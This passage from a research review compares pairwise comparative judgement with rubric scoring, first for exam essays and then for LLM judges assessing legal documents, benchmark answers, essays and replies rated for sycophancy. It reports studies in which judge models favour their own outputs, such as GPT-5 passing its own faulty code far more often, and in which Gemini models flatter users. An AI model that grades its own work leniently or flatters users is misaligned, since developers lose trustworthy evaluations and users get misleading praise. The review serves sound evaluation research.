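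Hamilton and Tawn therefore also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias from simulated assessments and then removes it. The correction eliminated most of the bias in their simulations, but it requires the exact pairing rule, which was not available for the GCSE study. The Bayesian methods of Jayasinghe and colleagues are another option, since several of the penalties are equivalent to Bayesian assumptions about how widely items differ.

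An uncorrected SSR from an adaptive study is poor evidence that judges agree, so the figure of 0.97 should not count in favour of comparative judgement. Adaptive pairing may still save some work.

### Do people compare better than they score?

Reliabilities for essays are high even without adaptive pairing. Advocates often say this is because people are better at comparing things than at scoring them one at a time. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) examined the evidence for this claim in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* and found it thin.

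Researchers who study comparative judgement usually cite Thurstone and the experimental psychologist Donald Laming. Thurstone worked with short statements and samples of handwriting, which a person can take in almost at once, and doubted that his method suited very different kinds of item. An examiner who reads two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may use a private standard to keep track. Laming argued that all judgements are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal". He recommended limiting exams to questions that examiners can mark objectively.

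Kelly and colleagues also point out that Pollitt defended the method inconsistently. He appealed to psychology, but argued elsewhere that Thurstone's psychological theory was unnecessary because the method works anyway. Either position is reasonable on its own. Some supporters accept that the theory is missing. Buckley and Kimbell, in *Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, write that much research on the adaptive version leaves the cognitive basis of judgement "largely implicit".

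Judges can also depart from the theory in practice. The *Editorial* (2022) in the Cambridge journal *Research Matters* reports that some judges found they could compare scripts only by marking each one first, although they had been told not to.

A simpler explanation is that comparative judgement collects many opinions about each item, whereas an examiner usually marks a script alone. Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to predict the effect of pooling. If one judge's scores have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

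k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

provided the judges' errors are independent. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, treat correlations of 0.50 to 0.62 between markers as moderate for extended writing. With r = 0.50, the average of 13 markers would have a reliability of 0.93. Reliabilities above 0.9 therefore don't require people to be any better at comparing than at scoring.

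Benton and Gallacher (2018) tested this explanation in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* They used the same 150 GCSE essays, which 17 other examiners had each marked in the ordinary way. For every comparison in the random-pairing study, they looked up the marks one of these examiners had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. This gave them a set of artificial comparisons of the same pairs, made from marks alone.

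They then checked how well each method's results correlated with the pupils' coursework in English language and with their results in English literature.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparison, random pairs | 13.4 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
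| Artificial comparisons from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for severity | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, adjusted for severity | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The artificial comparisons did about as well as the real ones. Benton and Gallacher conclude that putting two essays side by side does not in itself improve judgement. The advantage over a single mark comes from having many judgements and from removing differences in severity between markers, which can also be done by adjusting ordinary marks. Two adjusted marks per essay predicted the other results at least as well as 13 comparisons did, in a little over half the time.

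This result helps to explain why earlier research on double marking was discouraging. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, reviewed such research in 2014. Benton and Gallacher describe studies of this kind as fairly negative about the benefits, and suggest that they rarely adjusted the marks for each marker's severity before combining them.

The experiment covers one essay question and fewer than 130 pupils, so differences of a few hundredths between correlations mean little. The software timed the comparisons, but the seven minutes for marking is a rough estimate from a questionnaire. Unlike the ordinary markers, the comparative judges had marked this exam paper before, which should have favoured comparison.

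Supporters of comparative judgement reply that the relative nature of the decision is what matters, as *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* explains. Some evidence from outside exam boards supports them. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), online workers judged students' short answers either by assigning each to a category or by comparing them. Agreement between workers, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for categories and 0.80 for comparisons. Pooling judgements can't explain this difference, because the measure is of agreement between individual workers. However, these workers were not trained examiners, and comparison may help most when judges have no settled standard of their own.

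The preprint *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* responds to the claim that much of comparative judgement's advantage comes from statistical modelling. The statistical model probably matters little, because when every item appears equally often against random opponents, counting wins gives nearly the same order as the Bradley-Terry model. Comparing items also cancels out differences in severity between judges before any modelling.

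Comparison also has the advantage of speed. Comparing two essays took 3.5 minutes and marking one took about seven, so examiners spent about a quarter as long on each essay when comparing. Benton and Gallacher accept that this may be what makes it practical to collect so many judgements, but respond that marking could become quicker too, for example by asking examiners for an intuitive score from 1 to 10. Walland and Benton have since developed "levels-only" marking, in which an examiner chooses a broad level for each objective but no exact mark within it.

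Comparing a pool of judges with one person who fills in a long rubric is therefore unfair to the rubric. A fair test would compare the pool with several people who each give a quick score, and adjust their scores for how strict each person is.

### When reliable judges value the wrong thing

Advocates also claim that comparative judgement is inherently valid. They argue that there is no better evidence that one piece of work is more creative than another than the agreement of many experts. In their view, a rubric only interferes with the experts' judgement, because it replaces their understanding with someone's attempt to write it down.

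Kelly and colleagues object that the argument depends on who counts as an expert, which researchers rarely define. Pollitt suggested that parents, politicians and journalists could take part, and that their judgements might not count if they differed too much from everyone else's. An expert would then be anyone who agrees with the group. Removing judges who disagree is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the method benefits from a variety of expert views.

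Their best example is a study by McMahon and Jones in which students and teachers separately judged reports of a chemistry experiment. The students valued factual recall, and the teachers valued scientific explanation. Both groups produced very reliable scales (0.893 for the students and 0.874 for the teachers). These figures could not show which group had measured understanding of chemistry. The students' figure was slightly higher, even though they had judged the wrong thing by the teachers' standard.

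Low reliability can reveal a lack of expertise. In a study by Davies and colleagues, expert mathematicians and educated people from other fields judged written explanations of mathematical proof, and the non-mathematicians' judgements did not produce a reliable scale. But the example of the chemistry students shows that low reliability won't always expose a lack of expertise, because people without the relevant expertise may agree on something else.

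Bisson and colleagues, who used comparative judgement to assess understanding of mathematical concepts, agree that relying on collective expertise can look opaque, but they regard this reliance as a strength. In their view, a concept such as mathematical understanding means whatever the relevant experts take it to mean. That may be acceptable in research, but it is less satisfactory for a pupil who wants to know why they failed. Adding more comparisons on appeal, as Pollitt proposed, would not give the pupil a reason.

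Kelly and colleagues argue that researchers need separate evidence that judges attend to the right things, not that comparative judgement is invalid. Benton and Gallacher provided some evidence of this for the GCSE essays. The scale from random pairing correlated at 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks, close to the 0.85 expected if both measured the same skill and differed only by random error. The comparative judges favoured long essays no more than ordinary markers did.

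*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) gives more direct evidence, from a controlled experiment. Researchers at Cambridge University Press & Assessment took 40 GCSE scripts in physical education and made two versions of each, differing in one feature that should not have affected the mark. They tested four such features, on ten scripts each. Ten experienced examiners, who did not know about the changes, ranked the scripts in packs of four, and each examiner saw only one version of any script.

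| Change | Effect in logits | 95% interval | Approximate effect in marks out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neater appearance, without crossings-out | +0.19 | −1.28 to 1.66 | +1 |
| More legible handwriting | +0.93 | −0.02 to 1.88 | +5 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | −0.45 to 0.95 | +1 |
| Wrong answers deleted and left blank | −1.04 | −1.92 to −0.16 | −5 |

Blank answers had the clearest effect. The rubric gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, but judges placed scripts with blanks about five marks lower than scripts with wrong answers. One examiner described "a big gap in knowledge" in a script with missing answers. An earlier experiment by Bramley with chemistry scripts found an effect of about two marks in the same direction, though it was not statistically significant. A marker who follows the rubric question by question can't make this mistake.

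Handwriting had an effect of similar size that narrowly missed statistical significance. Two examiners mentioned it as a possible influence, and one of them had tried to ignore it. The average effects of appearance and spelling were small, which is mildly reassuring, but ten scripts per feature are too few to rule out a real influence. The interval for appearance includes effects of up to eight marks.

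The examiners' remarks were a poor guide to what influenced their judgements. Half of them commented on crossings-out and other untidiness while they worked, yet tidying the scripts had little effect on average. The SSR of the whole exercise was 0.80, which meets the stricter threshold. The examiners' shared dislike of blank answers does not lower the SSR, because it leads them to agree.

### From exam scripts to chatbot replies

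The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises as more judgements are pooled, applies to AI outputs as much as to essays. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take four exam markers whose marks correlate at 0.50, but about 18 of the researchers whom Ye and colleagues surveyed about sycophancy, because those researchers agreed much less. Calling the same LLM judge 18 times would not have the same effect, because the formula assumes independent errors and a single judge repeats its errors.

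The recommended numbers of comparisons apply to AI models only if the models differ as much as pupils do. Verhavert's figure of 37 appearances for an SSR of 0.90 matches what the Bradley-Terry model predicts when the true variance is 1. Kinnear's 20 appearances usually gave an SSR of 0.80 for student work, but would give about 0.56 if models from competing companies were so alike in honesty that the true variance was 0.25. Extra comparisons would also not replace a varied set of scenarios.

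Adaptive pairing is less useful for comparing AI models than it is in schools. Twenty models form only 190 pairs, and LLM judges can compare every pair on every scenario at modest cost. A researcher who compares every pair avoids the inflated SSR. Adaptive pairing becomes more attractive with hundreds of models or expensive human judges, and the corrections by Hamilton and Tawn then become relevant.

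Whether comparison improves individual judgements may depend on the judge, and early evidence for LLM judges is more favourable than Benton and Gallacher's result for examiners. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two LLM judges assessed six possible replies to each of 300 situations. Their assessments correlated at .36 when they scored the replies separately and at .71 when they compared them directly. By the Spearman-Brown formula, separate scoring would need about seven calls per reply to reach a reliability of .80, and comparison fewer than two. Comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often (73% of the time, against 63 to 69% for separate scores), but this gain was much smaller than the gain in agreement between the judges.

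The shared training of examiners is harder to reproduce. The judges in the physical education study had taught the course, had marked its exam before and received the mark schemes before they began, so they shared a standard. No comparable profession judges whether a chatbot is caring or sycophantic. Judges without a shared standard may behave more like the people who tasted ice cream, or like the chemistry students who agreed on the wrong quality.

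The effect of blank answers is especially important when measuring honesty, because a model that admits it doesn't know something leaves a gap where another model would guess. If judges of chatbots react as the examiners did, they may prefer the confident guess and rate the more honest model lower. Researchers can test this more easily than the Cambridge team could, because they don't need volunteers to copy out scripts by hand. They can replace wrong answers with admissions of ignorance in hundreds of replies, keep everything else the same, and see how the judges' choices change.

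## Experiments that compare pairwise judgement with rubric scoring

Testing whether comparison or a rubric measures quality better requires a standard that comes from neither method. Benton and Gallacher used pupils' results in other work. Yang and colleagues produced legal documents of deliberately different quality and checked which method recovered the intended order. They describe their data set, *JudgmentBench*, as the first public one from an expert field in which the same specialists used both methods on the same tasks.

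### Thirty legal tasks

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, the legal AI company Harvey's collection of work typical of large US law firms. They include drafting questions for a first interview with a client and explaining how and when a warrant expires. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. Lawyers using a rubric add points for the required content, structure and style, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

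The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the documents, telling it to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. They generated 50 versions of every document at each level, and kept the differences subtle so that comparison would not be too easy. As a check, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compared documents from neighbouring levels and preferred the one from the higher level about two thirds of the time.

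The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task, so none used both on the same task. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

The lawyers preferred the higher-level document in 66.9% of comparisons. With the rubric, they gave it the better score in 54.2% of pairs (counting a tie as half), only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Comparison was also faster, at a median of 1.92 minutes per judgement against 4.73 for a rubric score. Both methods used three judgements per task, so comparison took less time per task as well.

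The researchers then pooled all the judgements on each task, ranked the three levels, and correlated this ranking with the intended one. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for pairwise comparison and 0.150 for rubric scoring. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random rankings average 0.

### Why the correlations look more dramatic

Pooling partly explains why the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 looks far larger than the gap between 66.9% and 54.2%, although both pairs of figures describe the same judgements. Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 judgements. If each judgement has a 66.9% chance of being right and the judgements are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap from about 13 percentage points to about 29.

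Using a rank correlation widens the gap further. Leaving ties aside, a rank correlation over three levels can take only four values. It is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, −0.5 if one level moves from one end to the other, and −1 if the order is reversed, so any mistake lowers a task's correlation by at least 0.5. Comparison ordered all three levels correctly in between 23 and 25 of the 30 tasks, which is enough for an average of 0.908.

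More lawyers would bring this figure closer to 1 even if no individual lawyer judged any better. More rubric scores might not help, because their average converges on the order the criteria imply, which may be wrong. Comparison has the same problem if most judges prefer the wrong thing.

The experiment provides much less evidence about reliability. A lawyer's preference matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, and any two lawyers agreed 55.3% of the time. If two lawyers each independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would agree 55.7% of the time. So the lawyers' agreement seems to reflect little more than a modest shared preference for the higher level. However, they were usually reading different versions of the documents, which makes agreement harder. Where several lawyers happened to score the same document with the rubric, their agreement was moderate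 (0.442, where 1 is perfect). Several lawyers compared the same pair in only three cases, too few to calculate an equivalent figure for pairwise judgement.

Lawyers with up to seven years' experience agreed with the intended order, preferring the higher-level document, about 74% of the time, but the seven with at least 20 years' experience did so only 55.7% of the time. With so few people, this could be chance. It could also mean that the most senior lawyers' idea of excellent work differed from what the model produced.

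### The longer document usually won

The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer document would have been much more accurate than the lawyers' judgements. The lawyers may have partly relied on length themselves.

To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to return for another 300 comparisons. The excellent document stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter before. These lawyers had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of their comparisons of the original pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

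The researchers separate the effect of length from everything else with a simple model:

share before = 0.5 + Q + L

share after = 0.5 + Q − L

Here L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and Q's share could be from 6% to 57%.

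According to this model, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent document 57.0% of the time if both documents had been equally long, which is not far above the 54.2% they achieved with the rubric. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the follow-up included only pairs with an excellent document and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Still, much of the advantage of pairwise comparison in this experiment may have come from differences in length.

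A preference for longer documents is not necessarily a bias. A longer memo may cover more exceptions, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents as well as lengthening them. Length alone also doesn't explain the lawyers' choices, since they preferred the document of higher intended quality about as often when the gap in length was small (64.0%) as when it was very large (65.7%). But in *JudgmentBench*, length and intended quality were so closely correlated that the main results cannot separate their effects.

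### Weak rubrics and costly penalties

The rubrics may also have been too weak for a fair comparison. On individual criteria, documents from different levels received the same points about three quarters of the time. For example, a brilliant memo and an adequate one get the same credit for naming the filing deadline. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria matched one of the six dimensions, but it was usually completeness, so depth and nuance had little effect on the scores.

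Penalties caused a separate problem for the LLM judge. The table shows how often the pooled judgements put the higher level on top.

| Judge and method | Good above intermediate | Excellent above good | Excellent above intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, comparison | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Lawyers, rubric | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Lawyers, rubric without penalties | 63% | 53% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, comparison | 87% | 57% | 70% |
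| GPT-5.4, rubric | 50% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric without penalties | 73% | 57% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 gave excellent documents slightly more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent documents got lower totals. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4's rubric scores ordered the levels about as well as its comparisons did. For the lawyers, removing the penalties changed very little.

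A longer document gives a judge more to find fault with. If the excellent documents did contain more errors, GPT-5.4 was right to mark them down and the intended order was partly wrong. A rubric for honesty could have the same problem, because deducting a point for every false statement penalises a model that makes more statements, even if a smaller share of them are false.

Yang and colleagues also tried seven other LLM judges, and all of them recovered the intended order better by comparing documents than by scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons, but its rubric scores favoured the higher level in only 46.5% of pairs. The 89.0% figure is hard to interpret because an earlier Claude model wrote the documents and length alone is almost enough to identify the higher level. The test with reversed lengths used only human judges, so it doesn't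 show whether the LLM judges relied on length.

### How an irrelevant difference can decide a comparison

*JudgmentBench* does not show how much of the difference came from dropping the rubric. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of pairwise comparison in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by giving LLM judges the same short criterion whether they scored one answer from 1 to 7 or chose between two.

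In one test, judge models chose between pairs of answers in conversations from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. The new style reversed about 35% of the pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences inferred from scoring each answer separately. The four judges came from the Llama and Qwen families, and the style changes affected the large ones about as much as the small ones.

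A second test used pairs of answers that were equal in quality but differed in style. Each prompt set three formatting rules that a program can check, and both answers followed all of them. The researchers told the judges to consider only the rules and allowed them to call a tie. Judges who scored the answers separately gave both the same score in 85 to 93% of cases, while judges who compared them called a tie in only 2 to 7%.

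Suppose a judge would rate an answer 5.1 out of 7 and a more confident version of the same answer 5.3. If scores must be whole numbers, both get a 5. When the judge sees the two side by side, the only difference is the confident tone, so a judge that reliably notices it will choose the confident version nearly every time.

The Bradley-Terry model then makes the problem worse, because it estimates the size of a difference from how consistently judges prefer one answer to another. If the confident version wins 95% of its comparisons, the model places it three logits ahead, the same gap it would give an excellent answer that beat a poor one 95% of the time. LLM judges are often very consistent, so even a trivial difference can look large.

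A coarse scale also hides small differences that matter, but Tripathi and colleagues found some evidence that this insensitivity was not the only reason separate scoring was robust. When they made answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules, both methods generally identified the better answer. After they made the faulty answer more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed.

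They also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in MT-Bench to sound more assertive. These models rose well up the ranking based on pairwise comparisons but shifted less in the ranking based on separate scores.

The judges in this experiment date from 2024, and formatting suits separate scoring because a judge can check each rule in turn. The three distractors would also affect a measurement of character differently. An assertive tone can mislead the judge in a test of honesty, since a model can be confident and wrong. But in a test of sycophancy the judge should notice flattery, so a method that magnifies its effect might help.

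### Rankings that match known accuracy

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that pairwise comparison often ranks models very well, even though its judges are easily distracted. They took five benchmarks with known correct answers, ranging from school mathematics to graduate-level science, and collected free-text answers from 10 to 27 models on each. An LLM judge compared pairs of answers without seeing the solution and chose the one it was more confident was correct.

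With OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the Bradley-Terry ranking closely matched the ranking by true accuracy on four of the benchmarks. Rank correlations were above 0.9, and only 6 to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, which makes the task easier, but they report that this had only a limited effect.

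The researchers also had the judges label each answer separately as correct or incorrect. With capable judges, the two methods did about equally well, and with OpenAI's o3 the separate labels were slightly better. Comparison was more useful when the judge was weak. For example, gpt-oss-20b can correctly answer only 4.9% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its separate labels put 38% of the pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 20% for its comparisons. The same pattern appeared in three of the four weak judges they examined. A judge that can't answer a question may still be able to identify which of two answers is less plausible, but it has no good basis for calling either correct.

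In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on other grounds. One of these was "echo", a fault in which a model keeps repeating itself after finishing its answer. In an experiment on 500 pairs, the first answer won 65% of the time in its original form and 29% of the time after the researchers added echo to it. Adding echo made little difference when only one of the two answers was correct.

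Echo distorted the ranking little because less accurate models also tended to repeat themselves more, so the irrelevant cue the judges were using happened to correlate with accuracy. Statistical corrections for length, formatting and preference for models from the judge's own family also changed the rankings very little.

These results are more compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues than they first appear. Irrelevant features matter most when a judge sees no relevant difference, and they distort a ranking only if they favour models that should rank lower. Tripathi's team created that second condition by giving the worse answers the attractive style. Remeli and Hardt studied models that had not been trained to win these comparisons, and they say they did not test models that had.

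### Marking essays and exams

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, tested five LLMs on essays by school pupils and by people learning English. They gave the LLMs a marking rubric both for scoring single essays and for comparing pairs, so the two methods differed in the pairing and in how judgements were turned into marks. In the pairwise method, each LLM judged 5,000 random pairs, and a small neural network based on the Bradley-Terry formula converted the choices into marks.

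With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with human marks on the school essays was 0.51 for ordinary scoring and 0.65 for comparison, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Scoring several aspects separately and combining the results gave 0.49. Comparison beat both alternatives in nine of the ten combinations of judge and data set. The exception was Mistral-7B on the learners' essays. This judge gave inconsistent verdicts on about half of the pairs when the essays swapped places.

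Two features of the design favoured comparison. Comparison used thousands of judgements, whereas ordinary scoring used one per essay, and pooling judgements can by itself raise agreement. The researchers also rescaled the comparison results to fill the whole range of marks, so an LLM's severity counted against direct scoring but not against comparison. Being unaffected by severity is a benefit of comparison, but it doesn't mean that the LLM was better at judging which essays were good.

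The strongest evidence for rubrics comes from exam questions with definite answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested six configurations of two language models, which answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded one another's answers. With a detailed rubric, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained only 0.2%. More expensive judges gave almost the same scores as cheaper ones.

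Most of this success depended on the official answer. When Lin removed the criteria and score levels for 12 of the questions but kept the official answer, agreement between judges stayed at about 0.88. When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement fell to 0.63, scores rose by 7% of full marks, and judges that reasoned for longer began to do better. Judges could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics problem, which they could solve themselves, but not to questions where they needed the official answer.

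Lin found no preference for length. One model's answers were more than twice as long as the other's, yet their average scores were nearly equal. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, but probably because they covered more of what the question asked.

The essay results are a reason for caution about scoring character in this way, because judging how caring a reply is has more in common with marking these essays than with marking a mathematics problem. Whatever guidance the judges had, even a rubric with 26 levels, their scores for the six essays on a question differed by no more than 4% of full marks. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Human markers or pairwise comparison could have helped to settle this, but Lin used neither.

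### Scoring against example texts

A study of primary school pupils' writing shows that a good scoring method can also be more efficient than comparison. In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) had 14 university students judge 183 texts in which pupils explained to an alien what a school is. Two students scored every text on a scale marked by five example texts with fixed scores from 70 to 130. The other 12 compared pairs of texts, six with half an hour of training and six without. All of them received the same list of criteria.

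| Method | Judges | Reliability of the combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores against example texts | 2 | 0.91 |
| Comparison with training | 6 | 0.82 |
| Comparison without training | 6 | 0.79 |

Each judge worked for about four hours, so scoring against examples gave a more reliable result with a third of the labour. The two methods gave largely similar judgements of which texts were good, with a correlation of 0.87 for the trained comparers and 0.81 for the untrained ones. Comparison separated the texts better, because the scores against examples bunched around the middle. Since only two people did the scoring, another pair might have agreed less well.

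Bouwer and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reliable comparison took more time in total than reliable scoring, even though each comparison was quick. *JudgmentBench* found that comparison saved time, but it measured minutes per judgement, not the time needed to reach a given reliability. Total time matters less for LLM judges, but for human experts it may determine which method is practical.

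Good examples take time to prepare and suit only one kind of task. Bouwer and colleagues describe a way to combine the methods. Judges first compare a set of texts, and researchers choose examples from different points on the resulting scale. Judges then score new texts against those examples. A developer could do the same with replies that range from blunt to fawning, and then score new models on a fixed scale without comparing each one with all its predecessors.

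### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers often use their own models as judges, which creates a conflict of interest that human examiners rarely face. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how much LLM judges favour their own work under several methods, using the same criteria each time.

Their measure of self-preference uses cases in which an answer should lose a comparison or fail a criterion. They divide how often a judge is too generous to its own answers by how often it is too generous to answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models also gets a ratio of 1, so general leniency does not count as self-preference.

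On tasks with checkable instructions, self-preference was clearly worse in pairwise comparison than in either rubric scoring or a single overall score. The researchers suggest that a judge recognises its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer alongside. They left the expensive commercial models out of this part of the experiment, so the result covers only open models.

Self-preference persisted with rubrics, even when the criteria were entirely objective. In a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to pass its own faulty code than faulty code from unrelated models. It judged 97% of the criteria correctly overall, but its mistakes favoured its own work. Lin found no sign of self-preference in the exam study, perhaps because an official answer leaves a judge less room to be lenient.

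On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with criteria open to dispute, GPT-5 inflated its own score by more than 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model inflated its own by nearly 11. Criteria about communication produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. This is a bad sign for measurements of care, which depend heavily on how a model communicates. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced but did not eliminate the bias in the test with checkable instructions.

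Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for self-preference barely changed their rankings, but the models they ranked differed widely in ability. A 4-point bonus from self-preference matters much more when a developer compares two leading models that are almost equally honest.

### Where each method has the advantage

Most of these experiments gave the judge similar criteria under both methods, so they mainly show the effect of judging in pairs. Only *JudgmentBench* also removed the rubric, and its result depends heavily on length. The evidence that judges do better without written criteria is therefore weak.

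Pairwise judgement helps when there is no official answer, when judges are weak or disagree about what a given score means, and when a researcher needs a ranking more than a score. It works best when the items have similar lengths and styles, or when the researcher can correct for differences. Scoring each item separately is safer when a judge can check the work against a key or a definite rule, when many items are equal, or when the judge may be assessing its own answers.

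Some features of character measurement favour comparison, and others favour rubric scoring. There is no official answer to how much care a reply should show for the user, which favours comparison. But one model may consistently write longer and warmer replies than another, and comparison can magnify this kind of difference. Judging honesty is often more like marking an exam question. If the researchers know the facts, they can give them to the judge under either method, and Lin's results suggest that this would help more than a longer list of criteria.

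All these experiments measured the quality of work, and a judge who can recognise a good legal memo may still be poor at recognising sycophancy. To test the methods on character, researchers could have judges assess the same replies one at a time and in pairs, with and without criteria, with the same total judging time for each combination. They would need to balance the length of the replies, and they could rewrite some in a more confident or elaborate style to see which method makes judges easier to mislead.

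## How well raters agree when they score honesty, sycophancy and care

Comparative judgement is worth using to measure character only if it improves on the rubrics researchers already use. Several teams have published how closely raters agree when they score individual replies for sycophancy or care. Honesty is harder to score, because a rater often can't tell from a reply whether the model believed what it wrote.

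### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters score the same 120 replies for sycophancy, from 1 (none) to 4 (severe). Each cell of the table shows how many replies received that pair of scores. The numbers are invented.

| | Second rater: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: 1** | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

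Percent agreement is the share of replies that get the same score from both raters, here 60 of 120, or 50%. Some of these matches are luck. Both raters give each score to a quarter of the replies, so they would match 25% of the time even if they scored at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

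Ordinary kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 4. Weighted kappa penalises large gaps more, usually in proportion to the square of the gap:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference / mean squared difference expected by chance)

In the example, the raters' scores differ by one point on half of the replies and match on the rest, so the mean squared difference is 0.5. Random scoring would give 2.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.80.

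A researcher might also reduce the scores to yes or no by counting 2 or more as sycophantic. The raters then agree on 100 of the 120 replies (83.3%), compared with 62.5% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.56. The same scores can give a kappa of 0.33, 0.56 or 0.80, depending on how it is calculated.

Kappa also depends on how common the trait is. If two raters each called 12% of replies sycophantic, they would agree 79% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement of 80% would give a kappa of 0.05.

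### Whether a reply is sycophantic, and how much

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight Gemini models with 350 prompts designed to tempt them into pleasing the user. An LLM judge scored 8,830 responses, and five people checked 73 of them. When the people gave a yes-or-no verdict, the average kappa between two raters was 0.58, or 0.52 including a pair in which one rater gave the same answer to every response they shared. On the five-point sycophancy scale, the average kappa was only 0.21.

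Part of this drop comes from how kappa is calculated. In the invented example, kappa falls from 0.56 for yes-or-no verdicts to 0.33 for the full scale, even though the raters never differ by more than a point. The figure of 0.21 appears to be an ordinary kappa, which counts near misses as full disagreements.

The panel was also small and far from independent, since its five raters included Keough and three relatives. The LLM judge's repeated votes had differed on all 73 responses, so these responses were probably harder to score than most. Keough treats the human ratings as a consistency check and has withdrawn an earlier, higher figure that the data did not support.

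It is also unclear how much the verdict reflected sycophancy. The LLM judge's verdict depended only on whether the response had refused the request. In one case, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", and Gemini called the user a visionary. The judge gave this response the maximum score for sycophancy but recorded that the model had challenged the user, because there was nothing harmful to refuse. The human raters tended to treat sycophancy and going along with the request as the same thing. Their scores for the two correlated at 0.71, while the LLM judge's scores for the same responses correlated at 0.07. Some of the human agreement on the verdict may therefore be agreement about refusal.

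Keough had four LLM judges score 1,200 responses, and they disagreed most about the moderately sycophantic ones. The average gap between the highest and lowest score a response received was 0.14 points for clean responses, 1.66 for moderately sycophantic ones and 0.63 for severe ones. The rubric described only levels 1, 3 and 5, and fewer than 4% of any judge's sycophancy votes were 2 or 4, so the five-point scale worked more like a three-point one. This makes it harder for a developer to compare two fairly well-behaved models, whose differences are likely to lie between the levels the rubric describes.

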